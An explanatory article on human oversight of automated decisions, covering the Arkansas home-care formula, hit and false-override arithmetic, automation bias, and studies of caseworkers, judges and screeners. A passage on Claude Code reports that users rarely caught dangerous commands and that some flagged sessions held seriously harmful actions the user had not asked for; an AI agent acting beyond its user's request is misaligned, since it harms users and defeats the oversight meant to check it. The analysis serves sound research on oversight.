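# Human oversight of automated decisions and the domain expertise it requires

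## What is human oversight of an automated decision?

In human oversight of automated decisions, people monitor an automated system and intervene to prevent or reduce harm. A decision is automated if software makes it, or if software recommends it and people rarely change the recommendation. Governments use such systems to decide who gets a benefit or which case to investigate, and infrastructure operators use them to run networks. These organisations rely on an overseer to catch the software's errors, and some laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, require them to appoint one. The overseer may be a caseworker, a control-room operator, a reviewer or an auditor.

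In Arkansas, for example, Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays carers to visit disabled people who would otherwise have to move into a care home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each applicant and set their weekly hours of care, according to the technology news site The Markup (2020). The state then introduced an algorithm that calculated the hours from a survey of each person's abilities and health problems. Many people suddenly lost a large part of their care, in several cases because of an error. States look for such tools because needs are rising while money and care are short, according to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, an article from IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan. Some smaller states still rely on a personal assessment alone.

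Suppose an 80-year-old woman who lives alone and has had a stroke applies for this funding. She needs about 35 hours of help a week, but the software calculates only 20. Whether anyone corrects this figure depends partly on what kind of software produced it.

### Three kinds of system

A formula like the one in Arkansas consists of fixed rules. The same answers always give the same hours, and a clerk could do the calculation by hand. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, counts such systems as automated decision-making whether or not they contain any AI (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). When the output is wrong, the fault lies in the rules, in the answers entered, or in code that departs from the rules. A fault in the rules or the code affects every applicant with the same answers.

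Other systems produce a statistical score, an estimate drawn from past cases. An agency might score our applicant's risk of entering a care home within a year. Police in Durham, England, used one such tool, HART, to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. A scoring system can be accurate across a thousand people and badly wrong for one of them, so one bad case does not prove it defective. The overseer therefore has to judge whether this woman resembles the people in the data, which is harder than checking a sum.

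Language models, the third kind, generate text. One could read the nurse's notes and draft an award with reasons, which may read well even when the award is wrong. An agent is a system, often containing a language model, that carries out a series of steps by itself. It might request the medical records, fill in the survey and book the carer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that real-time oversight may not be feasible when several such components interact, and that designers may have to build limits into the system before anyone uses it.

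### Where the person stands

The same nurse can have very different jobs in relation to the same software.

| Position | In the home care case |
|---|---|
| Decides with advice | The nurse sets the hours and has the software's figure beside her own notes |
| Approves each output | The software sets the hours, and no award goes out until an official signs it |
| Monitors and can intervene | Awards go out automatically while a supervisor watches them and can stop or change one |
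| Reviews on complaint | An appeals officer opens the file only if the applicant contests the award |
| Audits afterwards | An auditor draws a sample of past awards and checks them |

The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg gives a similar range in Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar. She adds that the AI Act's concept is narrower. It covers people who oversee a system while it is in use and can stop it or override its output (replace that output with another decision).

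A person's formal role in a decision can differ from their actual role. Durham's officers formally made the final decision with advice from the tool, but they frequently followed its recommendation. The EDPS cites the term "quasi-automation" for this and recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations treat the system as if it were fully automated.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, offer a sharper test, borrowed from the theory of computation. They model the software as a machine that can pause for a person to answer a question. The question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and the power to halt the machine does not count. If *x* is the applicant's data, then with no real question the output is either *g(x)*, the machine's function of the data, or nothing. The official can sign for 20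 hours or refuse to sign, but she cannot change the award to 35. With one real question at the end, the output is *f(m(x))*, where *m(x)* is what the person receives from the machine and *f* is the person's answer to it. In the most involved arrangement, there are several questions, and later ones depend on earlier answers. They hold that this arrangement has the greatest potential for safety. But their proof-style reasoning covers what an arrangement permits, not whether the person's answers are any good, so it cannot show that more involvement produces better awards.

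The position of human oversight in the process also limits how far a correction reaches. Tech Policy Press reports that in American home care programmes, people who win an appeal get their own benefits back but the algorithm is not changed, so the next applicant has to appeal against the same fault. Few people who need to appeal can find free legal help.

### Layers and standards

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a "deliberate" activity by people, meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job to an acceptable level. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to designate and train overseers, and a colleague who happens to notice something odd does not count as one. The work consists of monitoring, and of intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. It may be shared among several people and organisations. Oversight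 succeeds if harms become rarer and less severe, so a signature on every file does not show that it is working.

They separate the task layer, in which the nurse, the software and the agency produce awards, from the oversight layer around it, which they subdivide. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a reviewer raises our applicant's 20 hours before the award takes effect. Systemic oversight deals with patterns. For example, an analyst notices that hours for stroke patients have dropped by a third and has the formula corrected. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties and can demand changes. One person can fill two of these roles, and a nurse who decides with the software's advice both uses the software and oversees it.

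In Arkansas, a state judge barred the formula because the state had given too little public notice of its rules, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. But the state replaced it with a simpler system that still used algorithms and found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the advocates who fought the formula.

Gaube and colleagues set out three increasingly demanding standards for how well human oversight must work. Handover means that a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. This requires a signal that it has reached that limit, and EDPS points out that many systems have no mechanism for giving one. Under error detection, the overseer must find inadequate outputs herself and decide whether to override them. Synergy also requires that she leave sound outputs unchanged and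 that she and the system together do better than either would alone.

An example shows how far apart the last two standards are. An overseer's hit rate is the share of wrong outputs she detects, and her false override rate is the share of correct outputs she wrongly changes. Suppose the software gets 100 of 1,000 awards wrong. If the overseer has a hit rate of 60% and corrects every error she detects, she fixes 60 of them. If her false override rate is 10%, she also makes 90 of the 900 correct awards wrong, so the total number of wrong awards rises from 100 to 130. She reduces the total only if she introduces fewer than 60 errors, which requires a false override rate below about 6.7%. At 5%, the total falls to 85, which is synergy only if the nurse would have got more than 85 wrong without the software.

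### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) claim that an overseer can effectively reduce risk in this way if and only if she meets four conditions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A nurse who can see that 20 hours is too little but cannot change the figure lacks it. Nurses in Arkansas came close to this position when a federal Medicaid official told the state that it could not let them use discretion in allocating hours. Sterz and colleagues also warn of pseudo-options, which only seem to change something. A comment box that nobody reads would be an example. According to the EDPS, Polish employment advisers had formal authority to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, but some local managers discouraged or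 forbade overrides.

Epistemic access is knowing enough about the situation for the purpose, including which risk is present and which action would reduce it. This knowledge does not have to be perfect. If the nurse has the power to change the hours but sees only the number 20, without the survey answers, she has no basis for changing it. She also lacks epistemic access if she has the answers but does not know what a stroke does to someone who lives alone.

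The third condition, self-control, means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion and tedium undermine it. A reviewer who has signed 200 sound awards since morning may let our applicant's through even though she has the knowledge and authority to stop it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output against other available evidence or to stop looking for such evidence, often arises here. It grows with the system's reliability, because it is reasonable to attend to something else while the outputs are right.

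Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, meaning she has to want to reduce the risk. If the agency judges the reviewer by the money she saves, she has a motive to leave the 20 hours unchanged. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records and sent people debt notices, many employees approved notices without proper review because performance targets rewarded volume. EDPS classes this as a failure of intentions, though it could equally be a lack of power, since managers set the targets.

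Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. An agency therefore cannot fairly blame a nurse for an award she had no means of changing. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than participants who had one.

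The four conditions are a definition, so no experiment could refute them. Because "sufficient" means sufficient for the purpose at hand, one can always say after an overseer fails that something was insufficient. The conditions are still useful for locating a fault. For example, a nurse may lack authority or the training to tell a good award from a bad one, and supplying one will not make up for the other.

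### Two kinds of expertise

Epistemic access covers two kinds of knowledge that people tend to acquire in different careers. Domain expertise is knowledge of the field in which the decision is made, in this case what a person needs after a stroke and what a carer can do in an hour. Knowledge of the software includes what data the system uses, how it processes them and where it tends to go wrong. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) has separate entries for qualification in the relevant domain and for training on the system's capabilities, limits and possible failures.

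Some domain expertise is hard to write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. We can recognise a face among thousands, for example, but usually can't say which features we recognise it by. Polanyi thought we rely on the particulars while attending to the whole they form. A nurse who has visited hundreds of homes may see from the way our applicant turns from the sink that she is likely to fall, yet be unable to name the sign. Nobody can write a survey question about a sign they can't name, so the formula never includes it. A statistical system can find patterns that no one has put into words, but only in data that someone recorded.

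Tacit knowledge differs from contextual judgement, which is deciding by facts of the particular case that the system's inputs or rules do not capture. For example, the nurse can easily state that the daughter who used to cook has moved away. Tacit knowledge is difficult to act on because she cannot put it into words. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after each override may let an output stand if they expect to have no good explanation for overriding it. There is still a reason to require the report, because an unexplained hunch may also be habit or prejudice, and we cannot tell which from the nurse's confidence.

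Expertise in the field does not by itself make someone a good overseer. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists who knew the subject matter 20 minutes to check a language model's marking of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They thought more highly of approaches such as looking for undeserved points with the model's strengths and weaknesses in mind, and they asked for insight into how the model worked, among other things. The workshops recorded how people experienced the task and did not measure how many errors they caught.

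A nurse and a programmer can each miss the same fault. The nurse sees that 20 hours is too little for our applicant and changes it if she is allowed to, but she has no way of knowing that a coding error has cut the hours of everyone with the same condition. The programmer could find the error if someone asked him to look, but 20 seems like an ordinary output to him. The company that implemented the tool in Arkansas made an error of this kind, and The Markup reports that advocates discovered it only during a lawsuit.

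## How often do overseers catch the system's errors?

Whether an overseer lowers the total number of errors depends on how often the system is wrong as well as on her own two rates. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* her hit rate and *f* her false override rate, and assume that she corrects every error she detects. Her work then lowers the total only if

*h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

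Suppose that 500 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, so *e* is 5%. An overseer with a hit rate of 60% and a false override rate of 5% fixes 300 errors but introduces 475 new ones among the 9,500 correct decisions. The agency ends up with 675 errors instead of 500. There are nineteen correct decisions for every wrong one, so even a 5% false override rate creates more errors than she fixes. With the same hit rate, she would break even at a false override rate of about 3.2%.

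| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors in 10,000 decisions | Errors fixed at a 60% hit rate | Highest false override rate that does no net damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 15% |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 0.06% |

The better a system is, the better its overseer must be at distinguishing wrong outputs from sound ones. Telling her to override only when she is certain may not help, because she will also let more errors through.

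The inequality means that more than half of her overrides must be of wrong outputs. In the example, only 300 of 775 are, or 39%. An agency can check this without knowing how often the system errs, by sampling her overrides and finding out how many were justified, but the sample would give no information about the errors she let pass.

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose instead that each wrong output leaves a disabled person with too few hours of care, while each false override gives someone a few hours more than they need. If the agency considers the first error twice as bad as the second, the overseer prevents 600 units of harm and causes 475. She does more good than harm as long as a wrong output is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false override. But if her false overrides mostly cut correct awards, she does more harm than good, because each one leaves someone without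 care they need.

The assumption that a nurse fully corrects every error she detects is also optimistic. She may see that 20 hours is too little for a woman who needs 35, but raise the award only to 28.

### Combinations compared with people and software alone

An experiment can show whether the inequality held without measuring *h* and *f*, by comparing the software's accuracy with the accuracy of the decisions people made after seeing its output. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, and drew 370 comparisons from them. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the software's input.

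Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By this measure, people with software did better on average than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the software, by 0.23.

People and software together did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the software (*g* = 0.46). When the software was better, the combination did worse than the software alone (*g* = −0.54), which means people's changes did more harm than good.

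One of the experiments produced both results with equally accurate software. When participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, the software was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with the software 69%. They would have done better to accept every output. When participants classified pictures of birds, the software was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with the software 90%. They must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the software's every 27 errors (63%). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement over the software's. The results fit this hypothesis, but they did not test it.

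The type of task mattered too. When people chose from fixed options, as an official does in approving or refusing a claim, the person and software together scored 0.27 lower than the better of the two alone. When people produced open-ended content, the combination scored 0.19 higher, though this gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Neither showing the software's confidence nor explaining its outputs made a significant difference.

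These averages cover very different experiments, with participants including doctors, students and online workers, so no agency can infer its own result from them. The comparison with "the better of the two" is also slightly biased against the combination, because chance tends to raise the higher of two noisy scores. That bias could explain part of a small deficit like 0.23, but hardly the gap between 0.46 and −0.54.

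Results for generative AI are similar to those for earlier systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search the literature and extract results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone. The pipeline may also have made unnoticed mistakes, since the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

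### Following too much and overriding too much

Automation bias makes overseers catch fewer of the system's errors. Ben Green of the University of Michigan describes two resulting kinds of error in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). In an omission error, the overseer fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, a caseworker might leave a file unopened because the software did not flag it. In a commission error, the overseer follows the system's advice despite contradictory evidence. A nurse might approve the 20 hours of care the system recommends, although her own notes describe a woman who cannot get out of bed alone.

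These errors have several causes. An overseer may stop checking after a long run of good outputs and so never see the evidence against a bad one. Another may see the evidence but give it too little weight because she assumes the software has taken it into account. Automation can also weaken an overseer's sense of responsibility for the result, and an output can change what she pays attention to. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and laypeople all gave more weight to a defendant's risk, relative to other considerations, after seeing a risk score.

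A judge who disagrees with a risk score may still focus the hearing on risk because of it. Green and Chen (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that many public decisions have to balance risk against competing goals, so a better prediction of risk does not necessarily make a better decision.

According to Green, automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. Having people make a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion gets better results.

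The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to disregard a system's advice even when following it would give better results. It raises the false override rate. The same person can show both tendencies, accepting bad outputs and changing good ones, if she can't reliably tell them apart.

Laypeople had this difficulty in an influential series of experiments. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about criminal defendants and predicted how likely they were to miss their court date or be arrested before trial. Some also saw the prediction of a statistical model trained on US Department of Justice records. The researchers paid participants in a way that rewarded honest predictions. In a second Mechanical Turk study, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision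 Making*, Green and Chen (2019) also asked participants how likely loan applicants were to default.

Advice from a model can make people's predictions more accurate, but Green cites both studies as evidence that people are usually wrong about when to depart from it. Participants had trouble judging how accurate the predictions were, and they responded to the advice in racially biased ways. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS abstract for a talk on the experiments, adds that participants became more risk-averse when they saw the scores. An overseer who makes these mistakes would add her own bias to any the model already has.

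In 2021, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested whether people at least catch the worst errors, with 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich. They describe the results in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on the Oxford Law Blogs. The students used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers had matched the two sources so that their estimates were almost identical, and each was off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

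The students changed estimates with large errors less often than estimates with small ones, and when they did change them, they tended to make smaller adjustments. Overall, their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. A large error is obvious only to someone with an independent idea of the right answer. The students had the same short profile as the model, and a profile that led the model to a wrong estimate may well have misled them too. A nurse who has visited the applicant, by contrast, has information that the software lacks.

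### A system with a known bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment, described by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who make hiring or lending decisions. Each chose between two applicants twelve times. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier completed a timed addition task and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen did in the relevant task.

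A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" model, which did not use gender or nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" model, which used both. It favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

People followed the model's advice only a little, with or without the warning. Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following its recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion and report no automation bias.

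But the advice still influenced the outcome. Professionals who decided alone favoured women over men. This preference disappeared in the group with the fair model and turned into a preference for men in the group with the generic one. The generic model therefore introduced discrimination against women, although it had too little influence to improve anyone's earnings. The participants' own preferences over gender and nationality also still affected their choices with either model.

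*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, with the reservation that participants earned money by choosing applicants who performed well, and the generic model predicted performance better than the fair one. Following the generic model was therefore right by the standard that determined their pay but wrong by the standard of equal treatment. The share of errors that overseers catch means little until the organisation has told them what counts as an error. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

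People follow biased advice more closely in some settings than in others. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five job candidates, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations. When the recommendations favoured one race, the participants favoured it too.

### The case against oversight policies

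These findings matter because many laws rely on overseers. Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them into three groups. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does. Fourteen emphasise that officials must keep their discretion. Canada's federal government, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when the decision's impact is high. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines the term, but they suggest that the overseer must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information without depending on its output.

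Green claims that people cannot reliably do what oversight requires of them. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign each output. Officials with real discretion tend to use it badly, and explanations do not make them better at spotting errors. He also thinks the problem is structural, because agencies adopt algorithms for predicting better than people do and then ask the same people to check the predictions. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of an imaginary hospital whose software diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and whose doctors diagnose 80% correctly. It is unclear how the doctors would know which 10% of the software's diagnoses to reject.

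Overseeing a more accurate system is difficult, but a less accurate person can still improve its results if she knows where her own judgement is good. In the hospital example, if the doctors replaced the software's diagnosis whenever they disagreed with it, accuracy would fall from 90% to their own 80%. If they intervened only where they had strong grounds, they might catch 40% of the software's errors and change 2% of its correct diagnoses. Out of 1,000 cases, they would then fix 40 and spoil 18, raising accuracy to 92.2%. But the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected suggest that people usually don't know where their judgement is good when the software is better than they are.

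The structural argument also depends on the system being better than the people who oversee it. Green writes that the algorithms governments use tend to be full of errors and biases, and some agencies adopt them to save money or to make decisions more uniform. A formula that cuts care hours may be worse at judging a person's needs than the nurse it replaced. In that case the meta-analysis gives grounds for optimism, since combinations of people and software did better where the people outperformed the software. Green's evidence against overseers is therefore weaker when the system is crude than when it predicts well.

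His second criticism, which does not depend on the first, is that requiring human oversight makes people comfortable with systems they would otherwise question. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. This defense implies that the tool is pointless, since a score that doesn't change sentences can't improve them.

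An experiment by Sele and Chugunova gives some support to the worry about false comfort. Two thirds of the students preferred the model to an equally accurate person, and that share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust the model's estimates. Students who could adjust the estimates also felt more confident in their predictions, although adjusting made the predictions worse. Green concludes that agencies should have to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system.

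### Professionals and real consequences

Much of the evidence that overseers perform poorly comes from studies of people who had a few minutes, a short description and no responsibility for the result. *Crowdworkers Are Not Judges*, a critique of research on criminal risk scores, objects to drawing conclusions about judges from studies that give online workers a few sentences about a case and a score. A judge has the case file and may have to give reasons for her decision.

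The two meta-analyses give mixed support to this objection. In the 2024 analysis, participant type had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 analysis, online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. That comparison is exploratory and measures improvement over people working alone, so it doesn't show whether professionals are better at catching errors.

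Evidence from the workplace suggests that professionals are worse at catching errors than the objection implies. Green reports that London police who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a match that was plainly wrong. The city's police chief has admitted that the system is wrong 96% of the time. Officers would make fewer errors if they rejected its matches at random, so its reliability can't explain why they believed it.

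American judges, by contrast, frequently override risk scores. They often detain defendants whom the tool recommends releasing, and in several places they have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The racial difference is hard to defend, but we cannot easily tell whether the extra detentions are errors, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released, and the judge may have considered facts that the score leaves out. We therefore cannot calculate a judge's hit rate or false override rate from override data alone.

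The evidence from child protection is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screening tool predicts the likelihood that authorities will remove a child from home within two years, and staff see the prediction when they decide which reports to investigate. Green cites an evaluation in which these workers overrode many of the tool's errors. The evidence comes from only one agency, but it shows that professionals can sometimes catch a system's errors.

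The largest recent numbers come from programming. Claude Code is an AI agent made by Anthropic that writes and runs software. In its manual mode, it asks the user for permission to run many of its commands. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These approval rates don't show how often users catch errors, because even a careful user will approve nearly all the commands if nearly all of them are harmless.

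To measure detection, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different testers and don't track anyone's attention over time, but the drop is what one would expect if people stop reading the requests.

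Anthropic was promoting an automated replacement for these requests when it published the result, so it had an interest in a low figure. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where none of their own code was at risk. Real users have more at stake, but some still approve harmful commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. An AI model made these judgments, and flagged sessions are not typical.

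Even a hit rate this low can be worthwhile if a dangerous command does far more harm than a needless refusal. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous, and users catch 13.6% of those and refuse 3% of the safe ones. In 100,000 commands, they stop about 14 dangerous ones and refuse about 3,000 safe ones. A needless refusal may waste a minute, while a dangerous command can delete a company's database. The refusals do more good than harm overall if a dangerous command is more than about 220 times as harmful as a needless refusal, leaving aside the time users spend on the other 97,000 commands.

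Many users decide that reviewing permission requests isn't worth the time, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks switched off. Yet the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans come up far less often than permission requests, and they concern what the user wants done, which the user is better placed to judge than the software is. Some of the rejected plans may have been good, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors.

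## When does domain expertise make an overseer better?

An overseer can know her field well and still misjudge when to override the software. Her expertise reduces errors only if her work has taught her to read such cases and she contributes something the software lacks.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how professionals' intuitive judgements go wrong, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied fire commanders whose intuitions were remarkably good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found to their surprise that they mostly agreed. They treat intuition as recognition, in which something about the situation brings back a pattern from memory. Intuition becomes a skill only when the environment is regular enough that certain cues reliably go with certain outcomes, and the person has had plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback.

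Nurses in neonatal intensive care seem to meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified the signs they were responding to. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. By contrast, Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein argue that this is because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast.

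People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century physician often predicted which of his patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. A benefit fraud investigator has a milder version of this problem if she opens only the files she finds suspicious, because she never learns how much fraud the others contain.

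An overseer's confidence in her judgment is weak evidence that the judgment is skilled. According to Kahneman and Klein, people cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill, and even experts can be confident about tasks they have no skill in.

### Information the software lacks

Even a skilled overseer's overrides aren't useful if the software has the same information and uses it better. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) set this out formally for judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The judge and the algorithm both have information *X*, such as prior arrests, but only the judge has information *V*. The algorithm produces a risk score, *a(X)*. The judge uses *X*, *V* and the score to form her own prediction, *h(a(X), X, V)*.

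The overseer can do better or worse than the algorithm, depending on how well she weighs *X* and how well she uses *V*. *V* may include relevant information, such as a defendant's mental illness, and irrelevant information, such as whether the local football team won that week.

When people and a statistical model have the same information, the people seldom weigh it better. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgements with mechanical ones. The mechanical judgements did better in 63 studies and the professionals in eight, with no difference in the rest. Much of the gap arises because people often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice. In an experiment by Goldberg, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality test profiles. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's diagnoses,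 and on new patients the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician.

An overseer is therefore most likely to improve a decision by using facts that the software doesn't have. Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) that is consistent with this. On average, an algorithm's predictions did not make professional radiologists more likely to decide correctly unless the radiologists also had contextual information.

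The conditions for learning and the need for private information produce different results in different jobs.

| Overseer | How reliable are the cues? | Does she find out when she was wrong? | What might she know that the software lacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judge | Weak, since she predicts what a stranger will do over several months | Rarely. A detained defendant can't miss a court date, and a different judge usually hears the case if a released one is rearrested | Notes on mental illness, homelessness or a threat to a victim |
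| Child welfare screener | Stronger for danger described in a call, weaker for harm in two years' time | Slowly. If she closes a report, she may hear of the family again only if somebody else calls | The allegation itself and how far to trust the caller |
| Grid operator | Strong in routine operation, because power flows obey physical laws | Quickly for routine switching, almost never for a major blackout | What a repair crew has just told her by telephone |

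The grid operator has the best conditions for learning, but that doesn't make her a good check on routine control. Kahneman and Klein point out that software also beats people in highly predictable environments, because people's attention lapses. She is more likely to be useful when something happens that the software's designers did not foresee, though she has had the least practice with emergencies. Kahneman and Klein regard noticing that a situation is unfamiliar as a mark of real expertise, so she may still see that the software's solution doesn't fit before she knows what to do instead.

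The screener's job mixes tasks at which she may be skilled with tasks at which she probably isn't. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals. An auditor, for example, may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much less skilled at spotting signs of fraud.

### Screeners who corrected a faulty score

The finding that Allegheny County's screeners overrode many of their tool's errors came from an accident. The tool scores calls to the county's hotline from 1 to 20, using administrative records on everyone connected with the call. If the predicted risk that authorities will remove a child from home reaches 18, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

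For a time, the database wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so workers saw some incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers saw with those the tool should have shown. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them which scores were affected, so they must have been responding to something else in the case.

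The workers knew what the caller had said, which the score did not take into account, and they could look up the administrative records themselves. If the database returned a zero for a parent with a long history, the worker could still find that history in the file. She might have caught the error with information that the tool was supposed to have. Catching such errors is valuable because they are common, but it is easier than improving on a tool that is working properly. The corrected score is still only a better estimate of risk, so a worker who departed from a wrong score did not necessarily make the right decision for the child.

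Allegheny's workers also reduced a racial disparity. Over four years, the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated was 9%; it would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone. In interviews, workers described assessing the family's situation as a whole and making allowances for the algorithm's limits. The smaller gap doesn't prove that their decisions were more accurate, because workers could also narrow it by missing children at risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced and found no significant change in disparities.

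*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a more recent trial that measured what happened to the children. For a random subset of 4,752 child referrals, supervisors in Northampton County received a risk score with the usual case records. With the score, they directed more foster placements and services to the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Because the trial compared experts who had the score with experts who did not, it shows that the score improved the experts' decisions, but not whether the experts made better decisions than the score alone would have.

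### Judges who overrode a bail algorithm

Angelova and colleagues made that comparison, and most of the experts did poorly. They studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The judges received a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. These decisions have an unusually clear standard of accuracy because the law allowed judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again before the case ended. The researchers call either outcome misconduct.

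A judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers, which isn't a mistake in predicting who is risky. To set such differences aside, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

Δ = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm),

where *M* is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants and 17% of them commit misconduct. If only 14% of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have done so, her discretion has added three percentage points.

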